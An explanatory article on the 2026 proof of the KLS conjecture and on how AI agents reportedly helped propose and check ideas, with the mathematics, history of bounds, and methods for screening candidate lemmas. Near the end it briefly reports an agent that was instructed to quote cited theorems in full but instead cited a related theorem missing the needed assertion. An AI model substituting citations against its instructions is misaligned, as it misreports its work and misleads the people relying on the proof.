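# How AI agents were used in Song and Zhang's proof of the KLS conjecture

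## What is the KLS conjecture, and what was proved?

The Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits (KLS) conjecture is a claim in high-dimensional geometry about how to divide a convex shape into two large pieces with the smallest possible surface area between them. It says that the best flat cut is always within a constant factor of the best cut of any shape, and that the same constant works in every dimension. Ravi Kannan, László Lovász and Miklós Simonovits posed it in 1995 while studying random walks in convex bodies. Zhao Song and Xinzhi Zhang proved it in October 2026 with the help of AI agents.

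An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It takes a step, such as running a program or handing a question to another model, then reads the result and picks the next step, until the task is finished. In an ordinary chat, a person decides what happens after each reply.

### Convex bodies and log-concave measures

A set is convex when the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside the set. *Optimal MM\*, bounds for convex bodies* (Bizeul, 2026) defines a convex body as a closed and bounded convex set with a non-empty interior. Examples include balls, cubes and simplices (the higher-dimensional relatives of the triangle and the tetrahedron).

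The conjecture concerns a wider class, the log-concave measures, which are the probability distributions on $n$-dimensional space whose density has the form $e^{-V}$ with $V$ convex. For the uniform distribution on a convex body, $V$ is constant inside the body and infinite outside it; for a Gaussian, $V$ is quadratic. A log-concave density has no valleys. An equal mixture of two Gaussians far apart is therefore not log-concave, and a surface through the valley between them splits the mass in half while passing only through points of very low density.

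Even without valleys, a shape can be easy to cut because it is long and thin. Take a box with one side of length $L$ and all other sides of length 1. A cut across the middle of the long side has area 1 and leaves a volume of $L/2$ on each side, so the ratio of area to volume is $2/L$, which is as small as one likes for large $L$. The conjecture therefore asks that the measure be isotropic, meaning that a random point $X$ drawn from it has mean zero and the identity matrix as covariance:

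$$\mathbb{E}X = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[X_iX_j] = \delta_{ij}.$$

The spread is then one in every direction. The conjecture still covers every convex body, because a shift and an invertible linear map can put any of them into isotropic position.

### Cuts, slopes and two constants

The Cheeger constant of a measure $\mu$ is the price of its cheapest cut:

$$h_\mu = \inf_A \frac{\mu^+(\partial A)}{\min\{\mu(A),\, 1-\mu(A)\}}.$$

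Here $A$ runs over all regions with a smooth boundary and with some mass on both sides. The numerator is the boundary measure: take the mass in a layer of thickness $\varepsilon$ around $A$, divide by $\varepsilon$, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. A small $h_\mu$ means a bottleneck. The KLS constant records the worst bottleneck in dimension $n$,

$$\psi_n = \sup_\mu \frac{1}{h_\mu},$$

with $\mu$ running over all isotropic log-concave measures on $\mathbb{R}^n$. The conjecture says that $\psi_n \le C$ for one number $C$ and every $n$.

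The isotropic cube, whose sides have length $2\sqrt{3}$, shows how this relates to flat cuts. A flat cut through the middle, parallel to a face, has boundary measure $1/(2\sqrt3)$ and leaves mass $1/2$ on each side, so the ratio is $1/\sqrt3$, about 0.58, in every dimension. More generally, the ratio of a flat cut depends only on how the mass is distributed along the direction perpendicular to the cut. For an isotropic log-concave measure, this one-dimensional distribution is always log-concave with variance one. The best cut of any such distribution has a ratio between two fixed positive numbers, so the best flat cut does too, whatever the dimension. Saying that flat cuts are nearly optimal therefore means that curved surfaces can't bring the ratio arbitrarily close to zero either, which is the difficult part to prove.

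Most of the work on the conjecture goes through a second quantity, the Poincaré constant $C_P(\mu)$. With $X$ drawn from $\mu$, it is the smallest number $C$ that makes the Poincaré inequality

$$\operatorname{Var} f(X) \le C\,\mathbb{E}\,|\nabla f(X)|^2$$

true for every smooth function $f$. If $C_P$ is small, a function with a gentle slope cannot take very different values on large parts of the space. A bottleneck makes $C_P$ large: let $f$ be $-1$ on one side and $1$ on the other, climbing only inside the narrow neck, and $f$ has a large variance with hardly any slope to pay for it.

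The two constants carry the same information. For a log-concave measure, as Letwin (2026), in *The KLS constant is $O(\log^{1/4} n)$*, records from earlier work,

$$\frac14 \le \frac{1}{h_\mu^2\, C_P(\mu)} \le \pi.$$

Bounding $\psi_n$ is therefore the same problem as bounding $C_P$ over all isotropic log-concave measures. Readers comparing papers need to account for the square, since a bound of $(\log n)^{1/4}$ on $\psi_n$ is a bound of $\sqrt{\log n}$ on $C_P$. Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) list a probabilistic form alongside these two in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*. If $f$ has mean zero and its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them, then the chance that $|f(X)|$ exceeds $t$ is at most $2e^{-ct}$, with $c$ independent of the dimension.

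Linear functions give a lower bound on $C_P$. Fix a unit vector $\theta$ and let $f(x) = \langle x, \theta\rangle$. Its variance is $\theta^{T}\operatorname{Cov}(\mu)\,\theta$, which is $|\theta|^2 = 1$ because the covariance is the identity. Its gradient is $\theta$ everywhere, so the mean squared gradient is also 1. The Poincaré inequality then gives $C_P(\mu) \ge 1$ for every isotropic measure. The conjecture claims that no function's ratio of variance to mean squared gradient exceeds that of a linear function by more than a fixed factor. This is the analytic form of the flat-cut statement, since the level sets of a linear function are hyperplanes.

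Older inequalities are much weaker. Payne and Weinberger bounded the Poincaré constant of a convex body by its squared diameter over $\pi^2$, but the squared diameter of an isotropic body grows with the dimension $n$. Bizeul and colleagues point out that it is of order $n$ for the isotropic cube and of order $n^2$ for the regular simplex. Most of that width comes from corners that hold very little mass. KLS replaces the diameter with the covariance, which reflects where the mass is.

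### Why sampling algorithms depend on the constant

Many algorithms use a random walk to get random points from a high-dimensional convex body, for instance to estimate its volume. The simplest such walk is the ball walk. From the current point $x$, it picks a random point $y$ in a small ball around $x$, moves there if $y$ lies in the body, and otherwise stays put. After enough steps, the position is close to uniformly random. How many steps are enough depends on bottlenecks, because the walk takes a long time to cross a narrow neck. The abstract of Caltech's *TCS+ Talk* (2021) compares the question to asking how good an expander a convex set is, where an expander is a network with no bottlenecks.

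Vempala (2021) states in lecture slides that the ball walk in an isotropic body mixes in about $n^2\psi_n^2$ steps from a warm start, meaning a starting distribution not too far from uniform. This gives $n^3$ steps with the 1995 bound $\psi_n \lesssim \sqrt n$, $n^{2.5}$ with the $n^{1/4}$ bound that Lee and Vempala (2016) proved in *Eldan's Stochastic Localization and the KLS Hyperplane Conjecture*, and $n^2$ with a constant bound. For $n = 1000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, these are a billion, about 32 million, and one million steps. The proof lowers the number of steps guaranteed to give a reliable sample, but it does not make the walk itself faster. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the Poincaré Constant of Isotropic Log-Concave Measures* that KLS bounds enter the running times of algorithms for volume and for rounding (bringing a body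 close to isotropic position) in a similar way.

### The theorem and its authors

Song and Zhang (2026), in *An $O(1)$ Bound for the KLS Constant*, prove that there are universal constants $C$ and $C'$ such that

$$\psi_n \le C \quad\text{for every } n, \qquad\qquad C_P(\mu) \le C' \quad\text{for every isotropic log-concave } \mu.$$

Either half follows from the other, given the comparison between the two constants. The abstract gives no numerical value for $C$ or $C'$. The version of 4 October 2026 is 140 pages long. It replaced a first version, dated 1 October, that had a slightly weaker bound.

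Xinzhi Zhang is a Senior Researcher in the Machine Learning and Optimization group at Microsoft Research, according to *Solving a 31-year-old grand challenge in mathematics* (2026), a Microsoft Research blog post of 21 October that Zhang wrote. The post credits the proof to "two researchers" and places only Zhang at Microsoft. Song's affiliation at the time of the proof is unconfirmed. The Institute for Advanced Study's profile *Zhao Song* describes a past member who took a doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin in 2019 and works on machine learning and theoretical computer science. This is probably the same person, since the field fits, but the profile doesn't mention KLS or a current employer.

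### Three decades of bounds

Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits proved that $\psi_n$ grows no faster than $\sqrt n$. The first improvement combined a comparison by Sergey Bobkov with an estimate by Olivier Guédon and Emanuel Milman of how far the length of a random vector differs from its typical value. In 2013 Ronen Eldan introduced stochastic localization, and nearly all later progress relies on it.

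The method multiplies the density by a random factor that changes over time. The factor tilts the measure in a random direction and includes a Gaussian that grows narrower, and averaging over the randomness gives back the original measure. By time $t$ the potential $V$ has gained curvature $t$ in every direction, and measures with that much curvature are easily shown to have a Cheeger constant of order at least $\sqrt t$. However, a region that starts with half the mass may end up with almost none or almost all of it. The bound improves the longer large sets keep a constant share of the mass, so a proof requires finding the longest time for which they do, as the open-problem collection *Randomstrasse101* (2026) explains.

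Yin Tat Lee and Santosh Vempala used this to prove a bound of order $n^{1/4}$. Chen (2020), in *An Almost Constant Lower Bound of the Isoperimetric Coefficient*, proved a bound that grows more slowly than any positive power of $n$, which changed expectations about the problem. Boaz Klartag and Joseph Lehec lowered the bound to a power of $\log n$. Arun Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala reduced the exponent, and Klartag reduced it again in 2023.

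| Year | Authors | Upper bound on $\psi_n$, up to constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Kannan, Lovász and Simonovits | $\sqrt n$ |
| 2011 | Guédon and Milman, with Bobkov's comparison | $n^{5/12}$ |
| 2013 | Eldan, with Guédon and Milman's estimate | $n^{1/3}\sqrt{\log n}$ |
| 2016 | Lee and Vempala | $n^{1/4}$ |
| 2020 | Chen | $\exp(C\sqrt{\log n}\,\log\log n)$ |
| 2022 | Klartag and Lehec | $(\log n)^5$ |
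| 2022 | Jambulapati, Lee and Vempala | $(\log n)^{3.2226}$ |
| 2023 | Klartag | $\sqrt{\log n}$ |
| July 2026 | Letwin | $(\log n)^{1/4}$ |

These bounds describe growth, and comparing them at a particular $n$ can mislead. For $n$ equal to one million, with the constants set to one, $\sqrt n$ is 1000 while $(\log n)^5$ is about 500,000, so the 2022 bound is far worse there, although it is better for large enough $n$. The last two rows give about 3.7 and 1.9. The fourth root of $\log n$ reaches 10 only when $n$ has more than 4,300 digits. By the summer of 2026, very little growth remained to remove for practical purposes, but the conjecture, which says that the worst case does not get worse at all as $n$ grows, was still unproved.

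Klartag and Lehec had already solved two weaker problems that KLS implies. Bourgain's slicing problem, which they solved with the help of a bound by Qingyang Guan, asks whether every convex body of volume one has a flat section whose area is at least some universal constant. The thin-shell conjecture says that an isotropic log-concave random vector almost always has length within a constant of $\sqrt n$. It follows from KLS by putting $f(x) = |x|^2$ into the Poincaré inequality. The gradient is $2x$, its mean square is $4n$, and so $\operatorname{Var}(|X|^2) \le 4n\,C_P(\mu)$. In March 2026 *Randomstrasse101* still listed KLS as open.

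### What was ready by the end of summer 2026

In July 2026 Chen and Klartag (2026), in *Digesting the proof of the sharp thin-shell inequality*, found the best possible constant in the thin-shell theorem:

$$\operatorname{Var}(|X|^2) \le 8n$$

for every isotropic log-concave $X$. It follows that $|X|$ differs from $\sqrt n$ by at most $\sqrt 8$, about 2.8, in root mean square. In dimension 10,000 that is a shell of radius 100 and thickness of about 3. Equality holds when the coordinates are independent exponential variables shifted to have mean zero. Each squared coordinate then has variance 8, and the variances add up.

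The proof represents $\mu$ as the image of another density, $e^{-\varphi}$ with $\varphi$ convex, under the gradient map of $\varphi$, and studies the matrix $H$ of second derivatives of $\varphi$. It does not use stochastic localization. On average $H$ is the identity. Let $N$ be the average sum of the squares of its entries, and $D$ a measure of how much those entries vary from place to place. A Poincaré inequality with constant one, which holds in a geometry adapted to $\varphi$, gives $N - n \le D$. Differentiating the equation that links $\varphi$ to $\mu$, and using an elementary identity for the third derivatives, gives $N \ge 2D$. So $N \ge 2(N-n)$, which means $N \le 2n$, and a known inequality with a factor of 4 then gives the thin-shell bound of $8n$. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Pro produced the initial proof. In his prompts, Yuansi Chen had pointed the model to an earlier paper by Klartag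 and suggested bootstrapping a bound of this kind. Chen and Klartag then verified, revised and rewrote the argument.

The other ingredient is a bound on third moments. Define

$$\kappa_n = \sup_{X}\ \sup_{|\theta|=1} \big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\langle X,\theta\rangle\, X\otimes X\big]\big\|_{HS},$$

where $X \otimes X$ is the matrix with entries $X_iX_j$ and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The quantity measures lopsidedness, and it vanishes for a distribution that is symmetric about the origin. It matters because in stochastic localization the third moments govern how the covariance changes with time, and thus how long the process can safely run.

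Letwin showed that $\kappa_n^2 \le 8$ in every dimension, by first extending the thin-shell inequality from $|X|^2$ to all quadratic forms: $\operatorname{Var}(\langle MX,X\rangle) \le 8\operatorname{Tr}(M^2)$ for every symmetric matrix $M$. Taking $M$ to be the identity gives back $8n$. Now let $M$ be the third-moment matrix $\mathbb{E}[\langle X,\theta\rangle X\otimes X]$ itself. Then

$$\|M\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle X,\theta\rangle\,(\langle MX,X\rangle - \operatorname{Tr}M)\big],$$

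and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|M\|^4 \le \operatorname{Var}\langle X,\theta\rangle\cdot\operatorname{Var}\langle MX,X\rangle \le 1\cdot 8\|M\|^2,$$

so $\|M\|^2 \le 8$. Bizeul sets out how the same bound comes from a small modification of the argument of Chen and Klartag. Klartag's work of 2023 already contained the inequality $C_P(\mu) \le C\kappa_n\sqrt{\log n}$. With $\kappa_n$ bounded, this becomes $C_P(\mu) \le C\sqrt{\log n}$, which is the last row of the table.

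An AI model also played a part in this work, though a smaller one. Brayden Letwin had noticed a link between third moments and the map $\varphi$. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro then pointed out a special case of the key estimate, and Letwin saw that the proof works for every symmetric matrix. The model also wrote the technical regularity arguments in the appendix. Bizeul thanks colleagues and a funder in the acknowledgements but does not mention AI.

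These estimates deal with linear and quadratic functions, so they could not settle the full conjecture, which is about all functions. *A Dimension-Free Bound for the Isoperimetric Constant of Unconditional Log-Concave Measures* (Mikulincer and Zadik, 2026) handles all functions, but only for unconditional measures, whose density stays the same when any coordinate changes sign, as for a cube centred at the origin. All third moments of such a measure are zero, so the bound on $\kappa_n$ gives no new information about it, and the proof needed another idea. The worst function for the Poincaré inequality can be chosen odd in one coordinate and even in all the others. Mikulincer and Zadik stretch the measure along each coordinate and add a reflection term to the usual differential operator. For functions with this symmetry, the new term contributes a positive amount, enough to bound $C_P$ by a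 constant. A naive count gives a constant near $10^{12}$. They expect a sharper version could lower it to perhaps 8, and it cannot be less than 2.

Dan Mikulincer and Ilias Zadik's account of the AI's part goes further than those from July. They spent about three weeks working with unnamed AI models on an approach from information theory. The AI then proposed, unprompted, to replace several key steps with an argument built on Dunkl operators, which combine derivatives with reflections. Four more days of fairly high-level exchanges produced a complete proof sketch. It was hard to follow, and the two mathematicians took several weeks to check, refine and simplify it. Their paper is dated 1 October 2026, the day Song and Zhang submitted their first version.

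## What did the researchers do, and what did the AI agents do?

Song and Zhang reportedly used AI agents to propose mathematical ideas and check intermediate reasoning. The two researchers signed the paper and are responsible for the theorem. It is unconfirmed who chose among the ideas and who wrote the proofs, so there is no basis for estimating the agents' share of the proof. The models used and the cost of the work are also unconfirmed.

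### What the authors and Microsoft have said

The description of these two jobs and the figure of more than 100 candidate approaches probably both come from Zhang's blog post of 21 October, but neither the source nor the exact wording is confirmed. The wording matters because "the agents proposed the ideas" would credit the agents with most of the invention, while "the agents proposed ideas" would be true even if Song and Zhang had rejected every one.

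The opening paragraphs of the Microsoft Research post describe the problem and the result without mentioning AI. The post has two subject labels, artificial intelligence and mathematics. The first is consistent with the reported use of agents but doesn't show what they did.

Song and Zhang state the theorem in their abstract without mentioning AI, and the comment line beside it gives only the number of pages. Zhang uploaded both versions of the paper, but that doesn't show who did the mathematics. The order of the names doesn't show it either, because it is alphabetical, as is usual in mathematics.

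Bizeul and colleagues, whose own proof relies on a criterion from Song and Zhang's paper, call that criterion the crucial step and credit Song and Zhang with it and with "several new ideas". Citations credit whoever published an idea, so this one doesn't show whether an agent or one of the two researchers came up with the criterion.

### The work, task by task

The table divides the project into eight tasks. "Unconfirmed" means none of the statements above attributes the task to people or to agents. It does not mean the authors refused to say.

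| Task | Who did it | Record that would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Unconfirmed | Notes and messages from the start of the project |
| Supplying background results | Unconfirmed | The papers and summaries that the agents received or found |
| Proposing ideas | Agents, reportedly; the authors' share is unconfirmed | Dated prompts and outputs |
| Choosing among ideas | Unconfirmed | Rejected drafts, with the reason for dropping each |
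| Writing proofs | Unconfirmed | Successive drafts of each lemma |
| Checking steps | Agents, reportedly, for intermediate reasoning; the authors' share is unconfirmed | Logs of the checks, including errors that got through |
| Writing the paper | Unconfirmed | The manuscript's edit history |
| Taking responsibility | Song and Zhang, as the named authors | None needed |

Song and Zhang may well have chosen KLS themselves, since it was a famous problem in their area. But they could also have run the same agents on a list of open problems and written up the one that worked. The number of attempts is unknown. It doesn't affect the quality of the proof, but it does affect what the proof shows about the agents' ability, because one success in one attempt is much stronger evidence than one success in fifty.

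Microsoft's post describes a bound from July 2026 as the best previous result, which matches the one Letwin proved that month. Song and Zhang therefore knew where the field stood by the time Zhang wrote the post, but this doesn't show whether they gave Letwin's work to the agents or the agents found it in a search. The difference matters because finding the right earlier theorem can be a large part of solving a problem, particularly in a field with thirty years of partial results. If Song and Zhang chose a short reading list, they had already narrowed the search a great deal before any agent started.

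**Proposing ideas.** The gap in the record matters most here. The criterion that Bizeul and colleagues single out concerns tilt averages. A tilt average is the mean of a function $f$ after the density of the measure is multiplied by $e^{z\cdot x}$ and rescaled so that the total mass is again one. This mean depends on $z$, and the criterion turns suitable bounds on all its derivatives at $z = 0$ into a bound on the Poincaré constant. Bizeul and colleagues trace the use of exponential tilts in this area to Klartag's earlier work on the slicing problem, so the tool was already in the literature. The new part is what Song and Zhang proved about the high-order derivatives.

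The report that agents proposed ideas could describe at least two situations. In the first, an agent receives the conjecture and a set of papers and proposes the criterion. In the second, an author suspects that the derivatives of tilt averages control the Poincaré constant and asks for a proof, and an agent suggests a useful lemma along the way. Most people would credit the agent with the central idea in the first situation and the author in the second.

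In accounts of related work, a brief statement is enough to show whether the researchers guided the model or it proposed an idea itself. Chen and Klartag described the hints in Yuansi Chen's prompts, while Mikulincer and Zadik said that their model proposed its change of method unprompted. No comparable statement has been confirmed for Song and Zhang, and their process can't be inferred from the other accounts because the mathematicians involved used their models in different ways.

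A dated transcript would settle the point. It would show when the criterion first appeared and everything the agent had received before then, including its standing instructions, any papers supplied to it, other agents' output, and summaries. Suppose an author summarizes one agent's failed attempt and adds a remark on what looked promising. If a second agent gets that summary and produces the right idea, the idea may look spontaneous even though the hint came from the author. A transcript of the second agent's final run alone would not show where the hint came from.

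**Choosing among ideas.** Suppose that agents produce 100 proof plans and only one can be made to work. If an experienced mathematician discards 95 of the bad ones, the chance of picking the good plan at random rises from 1% to 20%. The mathematician has then contributed a great deal without proposing anything. If agents did the discarding, they deserve that credit, and the case is better evidence about whether AI can judge a line of research. A log of rejected drafts would show who stopped each line of work and why, and whether anyone rejected the successful route at first and came back to it later.

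**Writing proofs and writing the paper.** A plan for a proof may fit on one page, but this paper is 140 pages long. The researchers, the AI agents, or both had to state each lemma precisely, prove it, and make the lemmas fit together. The upload record offers a possible clue to how this was done. Zhang submitted the second version about three and a half days after the first, and the submission grew from 42 to 148 kilobytes.

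Song and Zhang may have had much of the longer version in draft before they submitted the shorter one. The short time between the uploads therefore doesn't establish that a model wrote most of the new material, even though two people would struggle to write that much careful mathematics in that time. File size is also a poor measure of mathematical work, because it includes formatting and can change with the way the authors prepare the files. The manuscript's edit history would show when each part appeared, but text that an author pasted in could have come from a model, so one would also need to compare it with the agents' outputs.

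It is unconfirmed how the agents checked steps, and the possible methods differ greatly in strength. An agent can reread an argument to look for mistakes, or a second agent can try to prove the same lemma without seeing the first attempt. A program can test a formula on examples, or a proof checker can verify every inference.

A small step from the presentation by Bizeul and colleagues shows the difference. They use the inequality

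$$\binom{2d}{d} \le 4^d,$$

where the left side counts the ways to choose $d$ objects from $2d$. For $d = 1, 2, 3$ a program finds $2 \le 4$, $6 \le 16$ and $20 \le 64$. These tests could have exposed a false formula, but they don't prove the inequality for every $d$. A proof takes one more thought: a set of $2d$ objects has $2^{2d} = 4^d$ subsets in all, and the left side counts only some of them. "An agent checked the step" could describe either the three tests or the proof.

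The word "intermediate" also limits the claim. Suppose every step of an argument correctly shows that some constant at most doubles. After $k$ steps, it has grown by a factor of at most $2^k$. The final bound is still a universal constant if $k$ is the same in every dimension. But if $k$ grows with the dimension, so does the bound, and the argument does not prove KLS, even though a checker looking at one step at a time would find no error. Catching this problem requires reading the whole argument with it in mind, and the reported description leaves unclear whether an agent, an author or both did so before the first upload.

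Taking responsibility for the paper is the one task that the record clearly shows people did. Song and Zhang are the named authors, so they must answer questions and correct mistakes. That doesn't show that they found the arguments, because by October 2026 a human name on a mathematics paper was no longer good evidence of who thought of the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which covers a different set of results, says that the AI system generated the mathematical arguments. The company's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and took responsibility for correctness. Bizeul and colleagues also signed a paper in which, by their own account, ChatGPT found most of the proofs.

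### Models, tools, time and cost

There is no confirmation of which model the agents used in the Song–Zhang proof, or whether it was public or available only to insiders. We can't tell from Zhang's job at Microsoft, because Microsoft builds its own models and also sells access to other companies' models. Other mathematicians could try the same approach on their own problems now if a public model was enough, but they would have to wait if the work needed an unreleased one. In that case, a failed attempt to repeat the work with a public model would prove little.

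The number of agents is also unknown, and one can't work it out from the number of approaches, because one agent can try a hundred approaches in turn and several agents can work on the same approach, with one writing a proof while others look for errors.

It is also unconfirmed whether the agents could search the literature, run code or use a proof checker. An agent's design can affect how far a given budget goes. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) report that their most capable agent solved 9 of 353 open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. A basic agent, which alternated between writing a proof and checking it in Lean, solved the same 9 but cost more on the hardest ones. Without a description of Song and Zhang's set-up, readers can't tell whether the same model in a basic agent would have done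 as well.

The public dates show only when the project ended, so its length can't be calculated from them. Even a start date wouldn't show how many hours the agents ran or how many hours Song and Zhang spent reading and steering their work. In a two-month project, the agents might run for only a few days, or they might run day and night while the researchers check in once a week. If Song and Zhang spent most of their time correcting drafts, the agents saved them less work than the project's length suggests.

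No cost is confirmed for the KLS proof. A useful account would give the researchers' working time and the total computing bill, including the approaches that they and the agents abandoned. The Erdős work shows how much the cost per solution can depend on whether failures are counted. Tsoukalas and colleagues give a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Assuming \$300 is the average over all 353 problems, the whole run cost about \$106,000, or nearly \$12,000 for each of the nine solutions. If the \$300 covers only the solved problems, those nine cost \$2,700 together, and the cost per solution is lower by a factor of about 39. These figures are not estimates for KLS.

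## How can more than 100 candidate approaches be explored and screened?

Song and Zhang reportedly explored more than 100 candidate approaches. The figure probably comes from Zhang's post for Microsoft Research, and the abstract of their paper gives no count. A candidate approach is an unproven route to the theorem, such as a lemma or a proof plan. Screening means deciding which ones to pursue.

It is also unclear what Song and Zhang counted as an approach. A hundred approaches could be a hundred complete proof plans, a hundred lemmas within a few plans, or a hundred runs of an agent on one plan with different instructions. Two documented searches show how much the unit matters. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent called Rethlas that solved an open problem in algebra after drafting four proof plans. *Notes on Generative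 AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a later system, Danus, that proved 3,157 intermediate statements while working on one theorem. If Song and Zhang counted plans, their search was at least 25 times the size of the Rethlas search. If they counted intermediate statements, 100 is about 3% of the number Danus proved.

There is no confirmed account of how Song and Zhang recognised a failed route. They may have found a counterexample, met a gap that no agent could fill, or stopped because progress was slow. Of these, only a counterexample would show that the approach was wrong. Several other groups have published details of their screening, and mathematicians have long had standard ways to test a lemma, but Song and Zhang may have used any or none of these methods.

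### Trying a lemma on simple measures

The cheapest test is to work out what a lemma predicts for a measure simple enough to calculate by hand. Suppose an agent proposes that

$$\operatorname{Var}(|X|^2) \le 6n$$

for every isotropic log-concave $X$, which would improve on the factor of 8 that Chen and Klartag proved. Take an $X$ with independent coordinates that all have the same distribution as some variable $Y$, with mean zero and variance one. The variance of $|X|^2$ is then $n$ times the variance of $Y^2$, which is $\mathbb{E}Y^4 - 1$. The test needs only a fourth moment.

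| Distribution of each coordinate | $\mathbb{E}Y^4$ | $\operatorname{Var}(\lvert X\rvert^2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on an interval (the cube) | 1.8 | $0.8n$ |
| Gaussian | 3 | $2n$ |
| Two-sided exponential | 6 | $5n$ |
| One-sided exponential, shifted to mean zero | 9 | $8n$ |

The proposed lemma agrees with the first three rows and fails on the last. In that row $Y = T - 1$, where $T$ is an exponential variable with mean one. The $k$-th moment of $T$ is $k!$, so

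$$\mathbb{E}(T-1)^4 = 24 - 4\cdot 6 + 6\cdot 2 - 4\cdot 1 + 1 = 9.$$

Any lemma that implies a factor smaller than 8 is therefore false, and an agent can discover this in seconds. An agent that tested such a lemma only on cubes and Gaussians would have kept it and perhaps spent days trying to prove it.

A lemma can imply a smaller factor even if $|X|^2$ does not appear in it. For the exponential measure, the Poincaré inequality for $|x|^2$, worked out earlier, is $8n \le 4n\,C_P(\mu)$, so the measure's Poincaré constant is at least 2. Any lemma that implies a constant below 2 for every isotropic log-concave measure is therefore wrong.

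A better choice of function gives a stronger test. Let $f$ depend on one coordinate only, with $f = e^{aY}$ and $0 < a < 1/2$. A short calculation gives

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var} f}{\mathbb{E}|f'|^2} = \frac{1}{(1-a)^2},$$

which approaches 4 as $a$ approaches $1/2$. A lemma that implies $C_P \le 3$ for every isotropic log-concave measure is consistent with the linear functions, where the ratio is 1, and with the calculation for $|x|^2$, where it is 2. It fails for $a = 0.49$, where the ratio is about 3.84. So whether the test catches a false lemma depends on the choice of function as well as the choice of measure.

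The test is weaker against lemmas whose bounds involve an unspecified constant $C$, as the KLS bound does. Refuting such a lemma requires a family of measures for which the ratio grows without limit as $n$ increases, and the easiest measures to calculate with can't provide one. When coordinates are independent, the Poincaré constant of the measure equals the largest constant among the coordinates, so cubes, Gaussians and exponential measures have the same constant in dimension 1,000 as in dimension one. To catch a lemma that fails only in high dimensions, an agent must try measures with dependent coordinates, such as uniform distributions on simplices, which are harder to calculate with.

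### Searching for counterexamples by computer

A program can search a whole family of measures instead of a few familiar ones. Take the gamma distributions, whose density is proportional to $x^{k-1}e^{-x}$ for positive $x$. They are log-concave when $k \ge 1$. After rescaling to mean zero and variance one, the variance of the squared variable is

$$2 + \frac{6}{k}.$$

A program testing the factor of 6 might start at $k = 10$, where it finds 2.6, and then decrease $k$. It finds 5 at $k = 2$ and 7, a counterexample, at $k = 1.2$. The search stops at $k = 1$, where the distribution is exponential and the value is 8.

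The same program can also reject a true lemma. If it omits the condition $k \ge 1$, the search continues to $k = 0.5$ and finds 14, which seems to refute even the proven bound of 8. But that distribution is not log-concave, so the lemma does not apply to it. Before dropping a candidate, someone has to confirm that the supposed counterexample meets all the hypotheses.

Woodruff, Cohen-Addad and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini*, recommend this kind of search based on case studies with Google's Gemini models, mostly in theoretical computer science. They ask a model to construct specific graphs, matrices or collections of sets that violate a conjecture. They also have it write code to test small cases before anyone attempts a general proof. For one physics problem, the spectrum of cosmic strings, they automated the process. The model proposed a derivation,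 wrote a program to check it numerically, received any error messages, and abandoned the branches that failed. The search covered different derivation strategies, so it resembles a search through proof plans more than tuning a single number.

Rethlas also has written instructions to look for a counterexample whenever an intermediate claim seems fragile, by testing whether the assumptions can hold while the conclusion fails. Liu reports a case in which the counterexample was itself the result. According to a 2017 conjecture, certain polynomials attached to matroids, which are combinatorial structures that generalise linear independence, have only real zeros. Rethlas found an explicit counterexample in just under five hours. Mathematicians then turned the construction into a general method and used it to refute a second conjecture about the same polynomials, which the agent had not noticed.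 In a search over many candidates, one counterexample may likewise rule out several, but only if a person or an agent checks it against the others.

### Comparing a lemma with published theorems

Comparing a candidate lemma with known theorems can show that it is false or already proved. For the Poincaré constant, the exponential example shows that no universal bound can be below 4, and Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan proved a bound of 25 in October 2026. A candidate lemma that implies a bound of 3 is therefore false, one that implies 30 gives no new bound, and one that implies 10 is worth examining.

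Before October 2026, nobody had proved an upper bound independent of dimension, and any lemma that implied one would have proved the KLS conjecture. That was no reason by itself to reject a lemma, since some lemma had to do it, but a half-page proof of one would have called for suspicion. Experts had worked on the problem for three decades, so a hidden error was more likely than a short proof they had all missed.

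Finding the relevant theorem is often the difficult part. Rethlas uses a search engine called Matlas. In Ju and colleagues' experiments, Matlas covered about 13.6 million mathematical statements from preprints. It compares statements by meaning, so a query can find a theorem that is worded differently. In the algebra problem, it found a specialised result by Jensen that the proof depended on. Ju and colleagues think someone without expertise in that area would have struggled to find this result.

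A theorem found by search also has to apply to the new proof. The agent that checks Rethlas's proofs must confirm that a cited theorem exists, that its hypotheses hold, and that its terms mean the same thing as in the new proof. These checks didn't prevent an error in a problem about algebraic groups. The proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book, and the instructions required the agent to quote every cited theorem in full. According to Liu, the agent instead cited a related theorem from a freely available survey, which left out the assertion that the proof needed. The error was easy to repair because the book contains the right theorem, but in another proof the missing assertion might be false.

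Reading the literature can also keep the exploration close to approaches that others have tried, so Rethlas turns off its literature search in every other round.

### Asking a second model to look for errors

Most candidates that reach a written argument are too abstract to test numerically, so a person or a model has to read them. A model that is simply asked for a review often gives a superficial one. Woodruff and colleagues use a stricter procedure, in which the model writes a review, checks it for invented or mistaken objections, and then repeats the process. Using this procedure, the model found a fatal flaw in a preprint that claimed a major advance in cryptography. The preprint required a consistency property to hold perfectly, but its construction provided only a statistical version.

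In Rethlas, one agent writes the proof and keeps its notes from round to round, and a new agent reviews each draft. The reviewer receives only the written proof and its references, not the reasoning behind the proof. Liu gives two reasons for this separation: models that check their own proofs catch only slightly more errors, and the earlier reasoning distracts a reviewer. The rounds end when a reviewer finds no critical errors and no gaps.

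Even a good reviewer can leave a search with mostly bad candidates. Suppose there are 100 candidates, only one of which is sound, and a checker passes 95% of sound candidates and 5% of unsound ones. On average it passes 0.95 sound candidates and $99 \times 0.05 = 4.95$ unsound ones. The chance that a candidate is sound, given that it has passed, is

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 4.95} \approx 16\%.$$

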